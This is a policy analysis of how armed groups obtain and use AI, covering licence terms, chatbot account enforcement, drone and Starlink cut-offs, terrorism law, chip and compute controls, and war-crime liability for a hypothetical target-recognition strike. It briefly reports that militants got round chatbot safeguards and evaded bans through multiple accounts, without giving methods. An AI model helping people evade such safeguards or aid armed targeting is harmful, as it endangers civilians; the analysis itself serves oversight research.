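Meta's experience with Llama shows that licence terms do little to control how an open-weight model is used. Meta cannot see what anyone types into a downloaded copy, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. The Llama terms forbade military use, but people in China used the model for military purposes anyway (heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*). Meta then announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use it (Gizmodo's *Meta wants you to know it really loves America*).

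The licence that DeepSeek (2023) attached to an earlier model had an even broader rule, forbidding "military use in any way". On its face, that covered administrative work such as payroll as well as weapons. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to impose the same restriction on the next user, and the courts of Hangzhou had jurisdiction over disputes. The V4 weights come under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what they are used for. Anyone who uses V4 through DeepSeek's own service still has to accept separate terms.

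Meta similarly released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 does not limit what users do with the software either. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, called the licensing "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

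Removing the military ban from the licence makes little difference to militias, since none was going to be sued in Hangzhou. It matters more for respectable intermediaries, such as a cloud company that hosts a model for paying customers. Such a company has assets and lawyers, and would take a ban in the licence seriously. Without the ban, it has only its own terms to enforce.

### From sign-up to a report to the police

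Suppose a quartermaster in an Islamic State affiliate opens an ordinary chatbot account to ask for help with a weapon. The company's terms affect him only if several conditions are met first.

1. **Identity.** A consumer service typically asks for an email address or a telephone number, which tells it nothing about membership of an armed group. Closer checks apply to people who want something extra. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cyber-security and life-science users who need looser safeguards, and OpenAI requires approval for businesses that resell direct access to its models. The quartermaster needs neither.
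2. **Refusal.** The model or a separate filter may decline to answer. This is the only step that can prevent harm immediately. Juelich found that users had got round some of the safeguards, in words that ADF Magazine quotes from her study.
3. **Monitoring.** Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review some of it, according to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Reviewers see text, and possibly a rough location. They can recognise a question about explosives far more easily than they can recognise a member of ISWAP asking about motorcycle parts.
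4. **Penalties.** Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company commits itself to acting against people who may be planning violence, including by revoking their access, and users can appeal. Anthropic also forbids a banned person to return through another account, but Juelich's interviewees described using several.
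5. **Reporting.** Both companies' policies commit them to reporting child sexual abuse material. Neither policy contains the same commitment for terrorism. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may refer a case to the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

Closing an account without telling the police can have serious consequences. After a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June. It had not alerted the police because it did not think the case met its threshold for doing so. In a war zone, a company would also have to decide which authority to tell. Reporting a Tuareg separatist to the Malian army might lead to his arrest, but that army has a record of killing civilians.

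Published numbers give little idea of how well companies enforce their terms against armed groups. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The count included many kinds of operations, such as scams, hacking and covert influence campaigns, and a network may contain one account or hundreds. To judge enforcement against armed groups, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the company had linked to them, how long those accounts had been active and how many of the users came back. The Nigerian interviews suggest that some accounts may have been active for a long time, since a group has time to train a dedicated team only if its access lasts.

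With an open-weight model on the user's own computer, there is no account to close, a limit that the next section takes up.

### A drone that has left the shop and a terminal that has not

DJI, the Chinese company with about 70 per cent of the world's consumer drone market, objects to anyone using its drones in combat. In April 2022 it suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted to help prevent such use. It also said its dealers had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned to use the drones for military purposes. Unlike the AI companies, DJI did not announce an exception for governments.

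DJI has little control over a drone after it is sold. It can restrict flights through software, and in 2017 it added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was dropping explosives from consumer quadcopters. This was the nearest DJI has come to cutting off an armed group, but such restrictions apply to everyone in the area and users can disable them. In November 2025 the company announced that it would replace hard flight restrictions worldwide with warnings (Paterson and Khalil), which will not deter a pilot who intends to drop a grenade.

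Armed groups have found other ways to get drones. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen began dropping munitions from commercial quadcopters in mid-2023. The Houthis helped it obtain them, despite the two groups' ideological differences. Dass does not give the make, but no dealer's promise would have covered a handover between two armed groups. Islamic State had earlier bought through front companies and suppliers in Europe, the Middle East and Asia, so a dealer might have taken the buyer for an ordinary business customer.

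SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, can stop users much more easily. Starlink terminals are useless without the company's satellites, and the network needs each terminal's rough location to serve it. SpaceX can therefore switch off one terminal, or every terminal in an area, years after the sale. Under its terms, the ordinary service is not intended for use in weapons. In February 2024, responding to reports that Russian troops were using Starlink in occupied Ukraine, SpaceX said it would investigate any claim that a sanctioned or unauthorised party was using a terminal, and deactivate the terminal if it confirmed the claim.

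SpaceX's shutdown of Starlink terminals in Myanmar is good evidence that it can cut off users on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it looks for armed groups without prompting. In October 2025 Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, where Starlink had no licence. Many such centres operate in borderlands controlled by armed militias. But the stated reason was fraud, and the announcement followed months of press reports and pressure from members of the US Congress.

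In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army since 2023, came to rely on smuggled Starlink terminals, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024. That month SpaceX told customers it would end roaming connections in countries where it had no permission to operate, including Sudan. Aid organisations asked it not to, because ordinary networks had collapsed in much of the country and civilians and relief workers depended on the same terminals to receive money and coordinate food aid. The service continued, and the fighters kept using it.

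| | DJI | Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| What it objects to | Combat use by anyone | Weapons use of the ordinary service; sanctioned or unauthorised users |
| What it can do after a sale | Change flight software, which users may evade | Switch off a single terminal or an area |
| A cut-off | No-fly zones over parts of Iraq and Syria, 2017 | More than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, 2025 |
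| Continued use | Commercial quadcopters with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch from 2023, make not given | Rapid Support Forces in Sudan |

DJI has the broader principle, but Starlink is better able to cut users off. The Sudanese case shows why a company might hesitate to do so. Fighters and civilians often share one terminal, and SpaceX cannot tell from its satellites whether the person online is directing an attack or asking relatives for money. Cutting off an AI account is usually less drastic, because fewer people depend on it.

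### What a terrorist listing decides

Companies have discretion over most of these rules, but American law removes much of it when a customer belongs to a designated terrorist group. It is a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a group that the State Department has designated a foreign terrorist organisation, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or life if somebody dies as a result. Material support includes money, weapons, training, expert advice, communications equipment and services generally, with exceptions for medicine and religious materials. The supplier must know that the group is designated or engages in terrorism, but need not intend to further violence.

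*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2010, shows how far the US ban on supporting listed terrorist groups extends. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organisation, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The PKK was on the list. It had also signed Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment against anti-personnel mines in 2006, so it had already made the kind of promise that humanitarian organisations try to encourage. The plaintiffs argued that banning such training violated their freedom of speech.

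The court upheld the law by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help can free a group's other resources for violence, give it legitimacy and strain relations with allies who are fighting it. He added that a group might use what it learned about international law to gain time or manipulate negotiations. People could still speak independently in the PKK's favour, but they could not train it or work under its direction. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, found no good evidence that teaching people to petition the UN would help them commit terrorism. For this kind of speech, he would have limited the offence to people who knew or intended that their help would further terrorist acts.

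The dissent is more persuasive on the facts, since an armed group can hardly use lessons in petitioning in place of weapons. But the majority's reasoning is the law, and a chatbot is much more useful than a seminar. A company that knowingly gave a Houthi official an account to translate IHL training for his fighters would be taking a serious legal risk, even though the account would help them learn the rules. Anthropic goes beyond the statute in one respect, because its ban on material support covers organisations "associated with violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", whether or not a government has listed them.

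The offence requires knowledge, so a company does not commit it merely because an unidentified member of a listed group opens an account. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack simply by offering the group the same services as everyone else and failing to do more to remove it. Together, the two cases give companies a strong reason to cut off listed users they have identified and a weaker reason to look for others.

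A group's conduct in war only loosely affects whether it gets onto the list. The secretary of state must find that a foreign organisation engages in terrorist activity or terrorism, or has the capability and intent to do so, and that it threatens Americans or US national security. Terrorist activity includes the unlawful use of explosives or firearms to endanger people or cause substantial damage to property. The rebel's attack on the fuel lorry can count even if it complies with IHL, because domestic law still forbids it. A group that massacres prisoners but doesn't threaten Americans or US national security may never be listed.

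The United States listed the Houthis in March 2025 after they attacked shipping in violation of IHL, so the list is sometimes consistent with the law of war, but the two can quickly diverge. Mali calls the Azawad Liberation Front terrorist, and the National Unity Government calls Myanmar's army terrorist, but neither label triggers the American statute. The front's alliance with JNIM, which the United States listed in 2018, might trigger it. A company that knew its service was supporting their joint operations could face questions about helping JNIM, however carefully the front treated its own prisoners.

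### Whether companies should judge fighters

Many people think a technology company should not decide which fighters are legitimate. It has no mandate from the people living under either side, and it usually lacks the facts. It would need to know who commands a unit, what the unit was aiming at and how many civilians were nearby. Investigators in Mali and Myanmar have struggled to establish these things even with videos and witnesses. A company also has its own interests. Meta, which made an exception for American defence agencies, needs Washington's goodwill, and a Chinese company has similar reasons to please Beijing.

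This objection is strong when a company judges causes, but much weaker when it only refuses to help with certain acts. A company that declines to help anyone aim a weapon does not have to decide whether Azawad should be independent or who won Myanmar's election, and its reviewers can apply that rule to the text in front of them. The rule also denies help with lawful attacks. That may seem unfair to people defending themselves against an army that bombs their villages, but nobody has a right to a particular company's help in fighting.

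A company that makes an exception for one government's forces, helping them with work it refuses to everyone else, takes a position on who may fight, whatever its policy calls the arrangement. It can defend that position by pointing out that governments have courts, parliaments and export licences, but the defence is only as good as those institutions. The licence for Vectus Global shows that a government can approve the use of force abroad while publishing little about how it will supervise it. If companies published the conditions of each exception, outsiders could check whether the customer had to accept the limits that OpenAI describes, such as human judgement over the use of force.

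Refusing to judge armed groups can also do harm. SpaceX's network was useful to the Rapid Support Forces whether or not the company thought them legitimate, and it could not cut off their areas without also cutting off the aid workers there. A narrower response would be to disable terminals that investigators had tied to particular units and let clinics and relief organisations appeal. Somebody would still have to establish who is using each terminal. A court, a UN panel or a sanctions authority is better placed to do that than a company's support staff, but would need the company's location records.

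## Controls on chips, cloud computing and model weights

An armed group that downloads an open-weight model has no account for anyone to close, so some governments try to act earlier by controlling hardware. Compute governance is control of AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. Hardware is easier to control than software because inspectors can count chips, customs officers can stop shipments, and the most advanced chips come from very few companies. The computing power behind leading AI systems grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and a developer that needs so much hardware is hard to hide.

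Governments wrote these controls with rival states and large companies in mind. Most of what armed groups do with AI needs far less computing power than the controls cover, though a few uses would need the most capable models.

### Five levers and their legal status

| Lever | Status in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | In force in the United States; widened on 19 November 2026 | Chip exporters, chip factories and foreign data centres |
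| Chip location checks | A bill in Congress, still under negotiation in mid-November | Companies that export advanced chips, if it passes |
| Customer identification by cloud providers | In force for foreign data centres that use controlled American chips | Data centre owners and operators |
| Training thresholds | In force: 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | Developers of the largest models |
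| Security for model weights | In force for the largest models in the EU and California; no longer a separate item in US export rules | Developers of the largest models |

American chip policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that set quotas of computing power for many countries. It also controlled the weights (trained parameters) of some advanced models, but only closed-weight ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to the Government Accountability Office, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according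 to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect as the diffusion rule's replacement on 19 November. It formally repeals that rule and bases its main control on where a customer has its headquarters. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Myanmar or Haiti. Now they also need one if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies significant computing power over the internet. Data centres must therefore find out who owns their customers. The rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling, but exempts American-owned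 buyers.

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common data centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

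In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, much as banks verify theirs. It had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

Location checks are meant to catch chips that leave the country legally and are then diverted. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. The department could choose inspections, declarations by companies or signals from the chip itself. In the signal method, the chip answers a coded query from a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay before the answer sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

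Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could hide violations before the inspectors came. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treats location checks as a response to large-scale smuggling, but an armed group would want a handful of chips at most.

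Training thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out. California's law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety plans, including how they secure unreleased weights.

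Lowering the computing-power threshold in the EU AI Act would not bring a militia's targeting software under the Act, because the Act excludes AI systems used only for military purposes, whoever uses them. Most researchers who favour such thresholds see them as a way to choose which models to examine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using them as an initial filter, because better data and methods can make a model more capable without more computing power.

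The rules on weight security protect models that a company keeps private. They could stop an armed group, or more likely a state that supports one, from stealing a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). They don't affect weights that a company publishes. The November rule also removed the separate export category that the diffusion rule had created for model weights.

### What it takes to train a small detector

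Target recognition is the form of AI most likely to appear on a small drone, and it can run on a detector that draws boxes around people and vehicles in a camera picture. Ultralytics, a company that publishes a popular family of detectors, lists 8.7 billion operations per image for YOLOv8n, the smallest model in one generation, with pictures 640 pixels square. Training costs about three times as much per image, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the model after each picture. COCO, the public collection of labelled photographs on which developers usually train such models, has about 118,000 training images. Developers often go through it about 300 times:

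8.7 × 10^9 operations × 3 × 118,000 images × 300 passes ≈ 9 × 10^17 operations

The EU threshold is about eleven million times higher, and California's is more than a hundred million times higher. Only very large errors in the inputs would change the conclusion. The figure needs no doubling, because Ultralytics counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, although some developers count them as one. The number of passes is the least certain input, but even with 3,000 passes the EU threshold would be about a million times higher than the total. A graphics card that sustained ten trillion operations a second, as some cards sold for video games can, would finish the original 300 passes in about 26 hours.

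A threshold low enough to cover this detector would also cover student projects, crop surveys and medical imaging. A group also would not need to train anything, because trained versions are free to download.

But a detector trained this way would be poor at identifying lawful targets. COCO has a label for trucks but none that separates an army fuel lorry from a trader's. Software needs suitable pictures with accurate labels to draw that distinction, and no rule on chips or training operations controls those. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe a dataset of Chinese origin made for recognising radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They also report that Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, on small onboard computers about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a newer data centre chip.

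### Downloaded models and rented servers

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, need much more hardware than a detector, but running one takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it fills about 670 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a single server with eight H200 chips, which has about 1,130 gigabytes. By the November rule's measure, that server provides about one per cent of the computing power at which the new licence requirement begins.

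When a group rents such a server, the cloud provider has a customer name and a record of payment, can see that the server is busy, and can switch it off. The provider usually does not see what the customer asks the model. Due diligence under the November rule focuses on customers with links to China and other embargoed countries, and a small account in the name of an ordinary business elsewhere would give the provider little reason to investigate further.

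If the group buys the server, an export licence is the last legal check before delivery. After that, only a location check could help find it, and as of mid-November no law required one. The server also needs steady electricity, cooling and someone to maintain it. The Houthis, who run ministries and a telephone network, could provide these much more easily than a drone unit in the Malian desert.

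Smaller models avoid most of these difficulties. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that developers are rapidly compressing advanced abilities into such models, and that rules built around large amounts of computing power are poorly suited to them.

Someone who uses a frontier model through an account needs no special hardware, so the direct control is the company's power to refuse a request or close the account. Compute governance supports that control indirectly. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that few organisations have one, and while they keep the weights private, everyone else has to use the models through them.

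Publishing the weights removes that advantage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues in detail for controls on computing power, but accepts that published weights let one person with moderate expertise avoid the huge cost of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, usually takes less than one per cent of the computing power used in the original training. It adds that developers can stay below a threshold by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer.

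Governments have their best opportunity to act before a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. The EU's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations also apply to open-weight models, so the Commission can demand a risk assessment from a developer that publishes such a model in Europe.

### Skills have moved between wars; AI has not been seen to

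An armed group also needs people who know how to use what it acquires. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts below the level of a war between great powers make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous. They express the danger as a product:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Suppose terrorists attempt ten attacks in a decade, 10 per cent succeed, and each successful attack kills a thousand people. The expected toll is a thousand deaths. If training in a war zone raises the success rate to 15 per cent, the expected toll rises to 1,500, even though nobody is more willing to attack and the weapons are no more destructive. These figures are invented because Kempkey and colleagues assess only whether each factor is likely to rise.

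They examine three ways the factors could rise and state their judgements on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. On that scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely or probable" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90. The table gives their forecasts for a time when AI is more advanced.

| Route | Attempts rise | Success rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
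|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

They are more cautious about the near term. They still think it likely or probable that skills from war zones will raise the success rate of attacks, but unlikely that those skills will make attacks more severe, because human skill is what has spread so far. Ukraine reportedly sent about 20 experienced drone operators and 150 FPV drones to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian armed group, although the same reports judged that this help played only a modest role. People linked to Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to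 fly attack drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, before those reports, so Ukrainian training cannot explain that rise.

Kempkey and colleagues do not yet observe AI capabilities spreading by the same route, but they consider drone swarms the most concrete way this could happen. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using software that lets one operator choose a target while several drones coordinate the attack. Nothing comparable has appeared with the Azawad front, whose Ukrainian-trained pilots seem to steer by hand.

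The foreign trainers who demonstrated a chatbot to Islamic State's Nigerian affiliate come close to an exception. They taught its members to use AI, but the chatbot was a commercial service that the members could reach on their own. The case suggests that a group may get AI software from a website and learn to use it from an instructor, whom chip controls do nothing to stop.

Kempkey and colleagues state openly that their forecasts for more advanced AI assume armed groups will get systems capable enough to matter, but they do not estimate when. Their moderate confidence in the first route therefore rests partly on strong evidence that fighters learn from other wars and partly on an inference that AI will follow the same pattern. Their forecasts also concern catastrophic terrorism, so they cannot be applied directly to a separatist army that attacks military convoys.

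### Regulating use instead of hardware

Gupta and Reddie cite small detectors and targeting models as evidence that American policy uses the wrong measure of danger. They use the term "LLM mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. They think this belief leaves small military systems unregulated and also makes the rules politically fragile, because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent and thresholds became negotiable. When the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss which dangerous uses the rule would have prevented. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

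One proposed definition would treat AI as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it is immediately capable of such use. It would also cover systems that substantially help with either. A small targeting model could qualify even though a huge medical model might not. A crop-monitoring program would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining to detect military targets.

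Evaluators would then measure what systems can do. For a targeting model, they would specify the test images, scoring method, operating conditions and hardware, and could check how accuracy changes when the sensor is damaged or jammed. If tests showed that cheap chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would revise its thresholds. Gupta and Reddie do not claim that computing power is irrelevant. They acknowledge that developers could tailor systems to the tests and that a central testing body could favour companies with good access to it.

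Their diagnosis fits armed groups better than their remedy does. Such tests work only if someone applies for a licence or hands over a system, and a militia that downloads a detector does neither. The definition also does not separate lawful from unlawful attacks. Software that helped rebels hit an army fuel lorry on an empty road would count as weaponised AI, even though humanitarian law permits the attack. The legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which they cite as a model, is a duty of states.

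*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower test for military systems. It would require extra oversight when a system depends on machine learning that can fail in ways peculiar to AI and that contributes to decisions about lethal force. The test would cover a detector that proposes targets, even if an operator approved each attack, but not ordinary flight stabilisation. This is easier to apply than a test based on intent, but it also depends on an army or regulator being willing to carry out the oversight.

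Rules on use could still apply to those who supply armed groups. A government that gives an allied militia drones with target-recognition software is an exporter, and so is a company that sells the software. The rules could require both to show how the system performs before handing it over. This requirement would not cover groups that assemble everything from public sources, as Myanmar's workshops did with drones.

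Defenders of compute governance can accept much of this criticism. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* presents these controls as suited to a small number of general-purpose models that need enormous amounts of computing power, and concedes that they cannot reach specialised models that need little. On this view, a training threshold is not at fault for missing a drone's detector, because it was not designed to cover such models. The reply is fair as long as governments do not present the thresholds as a general answer to military AI. *Mind the Gap* (2024) objected that Biden's reporting rule, also set at 10^26 operations, in effect exempted the military uses of almost every model that then existed.

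Few of the uses in these cases would need a frontier model. Flight stabilisation, target lock and target recognition don't need one, nor do translation, propaganda or advice on motorcycles. Nigerian fighters used leading chatbots because they were available, but an older open-weight model would probably have been good enough for most of those tasks.

The exceptions are tasks in which the model has to supply expertise that the group lacks. One is breaking into a well-defended computer network with little human help, which requires an agent that can find unknown flaws and keep working through many steps. Another is help with biological or chemical weapons that goes beyond published material. Kempkey and colleagues cite a December 2025 RAND study, which found that current models could guide users through technical processes needed for biological weapons. An earlier RAND study, using different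 methods, found no significant benefit for planning such an attack. A group would still need materials, testing and an organisation that could carry out the plan, but who has the best models matters a great deal for these tasks.

Controls on computing power delay access more than they prevent it. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help researchers find more efficient methods, so that less computing power is needed to reach dangerous abilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise suggests that the controls may affect when and to whom a capability spreads, and that societies will have to use the time to prepare. A water utility, for example, would need to secure its pumps during the delay to benefit from it.

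## Who answers for an unlawful AI-assisted strike

Company terms, export licences and chip controls apply before an attack; afterwards, investigators have to establish who broke which rule and whether any court can try them. No group in Mali, Myanmar, Yemen or Haiti is known to have killed civilians by relying on target-recognition software, so this section uses a hypothetical case.

### The generator crew

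An armed group fighting its government in a civil war has publicly pledged to respect IHL. One evening its drone passes behind a clinic, where four men in dark overalls are repairing the diesel generator, one with a length of exhaust pipe on his shoulder. The drone's target-recognition software labels all four as armed fighters. The operator looks at the screen for about ten seconds and approves the attack, which kills all four men. The drone had fifteen minutes of battery left, nobody was shooting at the operator, and a map in the same room showed the clinic.

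Two weeks earlier, another operator had told the unit's commander that the software had labelled farmers carrying irrigation pipes as fighters. The commander kept using the software because it found targets faster than his men did.

### What the operator had to check

IHL required the operator to do everything feasible to verify that the men were lawful targets. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, so a fighter under fire may check less than one who is safe. This operator could have flown round the building, watched what the men did with the pipe or looked at the map, and any of these would have taken a minute or two. Reading the label on the screen did not count as verification, because the label was what needed checking.

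Suppose the commander had told operators to decide within ten seconds so that the unit could attack more often. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that attackers cannot excuse a missed precaution by citing time pressure they created. That must be right, because otherwise a unit could reduce its duties by working faster. The briefing also warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. An operator who cannot tell how unreliable a label is has no sound basis for applying the rules on distinction and proportionality.

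The unit had also failed to test the detector before the drone took off. To limit a weapon's effects, an attacker has to foresee roughly how it will behave. Human Rights Watch notes that data from one conflict may be a poor basis for testing software in another. A detector trained on pictures of soldiers in one country may mistake mechanics in another for soldiers. The group could have tested the detector cheaply by flying the drone over its own villages and counting the mistakes.

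The operator had to take extra care beside a clinic. Under Additional Protocol II, a clinic loses its protection only if someone uses it for hostile acts outside its humanitarian function, and only after a warning has been ignored. Even if the four men had been fighters, the operator would have had to consider the patients on the other side of the wall.

The group therefore violated IHL, and would have done so even without its pledge. But failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court tries individuals, not armed groups, and only for crimes the Statute lists.

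### What the operator intended

Article 8(2)(e) of the Rome Statute lists war crimes in non-international conflicts other than violations of Common Article 3, which a separate paragraph covers. They include intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities, and intentionally directing attacks against hospitals and places where the sick and wounded are collected, unless those places are military objectives.

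Under article 30, a person has intent if they mean to engage in the conduct and either mean to cause its consequences or are aware that they will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The person must also know the relevant circumstances, in this case that the four men were civilians. Under article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge.

| What the operator believed | War crime under article 8(2)(e)? |
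|---|---|
| The men worked for the clinic | Yes |
| The label was probably wrong, but the attack was worth the risk | Doubtful |
| The label could be wrong, but checking was too much trouble | Probably not |
| The men were fighters | No |

The two middle rows describe recklessness, or something close to it. In its cases against the Congolese militia leaders Thomas Lubanga and Germain Katanga, the ICC read "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty, which excludes someone who merely sees a risk and accepts it. But when the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, it held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, an operator who knew about the farmers and fired anyway would face a serious risk of conviction.

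An ICC prosecutor could still try to prove intent indirectly. The Katanga judgment accepted that an indiscriminate attack may amount to an intentional attack on civilians, especially where the damage to them is very great. A prosecutor could make that argument against an operator who approved every box on the screen for weeks, regardless of who was in it, but it would be hard to make about one strike on four men.

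There are good reasons not to treat every battlefield mistake as a war crime. Fighters decide quickly, with poor information, and a court that punished honest errors would be judging them with knowledge they did not have. With software, however, much of the carelessness happens earlier, when someone who has time to deliberate decides to trust an untested program. The program's label then gives the operator a reason to believe that the people targeted are fighters. The gap in the Statute predates AI, but target-recognition software makes it easier to claim an honest mistake.

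Proof would depend on records of which software version was running, what it displayed, its confidence level and how long the operator looked at the display. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan argued that nobody can establish accountability after an attack unless the system is traceable and explainable (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript of the 2 September session). Britain said that "traceable" normally refers to reconstructing a system's data and the logic behind its outputs (United Nations, transcript of a later session). An armed group running free detection software on a cheap onboard computer may keep no such records, and the explosion may destroy any stored on the drone.

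### What the commander knew

Article 28 makes a military commander criminally liable for crimes by forces under his effective control. It also covers a person "effectively acting as a military commander", so a rebel leader can be liable without holding a commission. The commander is liable only if he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that his forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them or refer the matter to the competent authorities. The crimes must also result from his failure to exercise proper control.

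"Should have known" is a much lower standard than article 30's, and the report about the farmers would help to meet it. But article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the operator honestly believed that the men were fighters, there was no war crime for the commander to prevent, and article 28 does not cover the commander's own carelessness, however serious. He can be liable under it only if the operator, or someone else under his command, had the necessary intent. If he learned afterwards that the operator had recognised the clinic workers, he would also have to act on that.

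The ICC has applied article 28 to the head of an armed group, Jean-Pierre Bemba. Fighters from his Congolese rebel movement murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges convicted him as a commander in 2016, but the appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was to investigate troops in another country and had given too little weight to the measures he had taken. A commander who sits near his drone operators and can watch the same screen would find it harder to use distance as a defence.

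The commander might also be liable for his own acts. Article 25 covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, even if that other person is innocent. The difficulty is again intent, although a commander sees many strikes and so knows more about the software's mistakes than an operator sees in any one attack. Suppose that one in twenty of the people it labels as fighters is a civilian, and that operators always approve. If each strike hits one person and the errors are independent, the chance that a hundred strikes kill no civilian is:

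0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

The commander can be 99.4 per cent sure that at least one civilian will die, although each operator faces only a 5 per cent risk of killing one.

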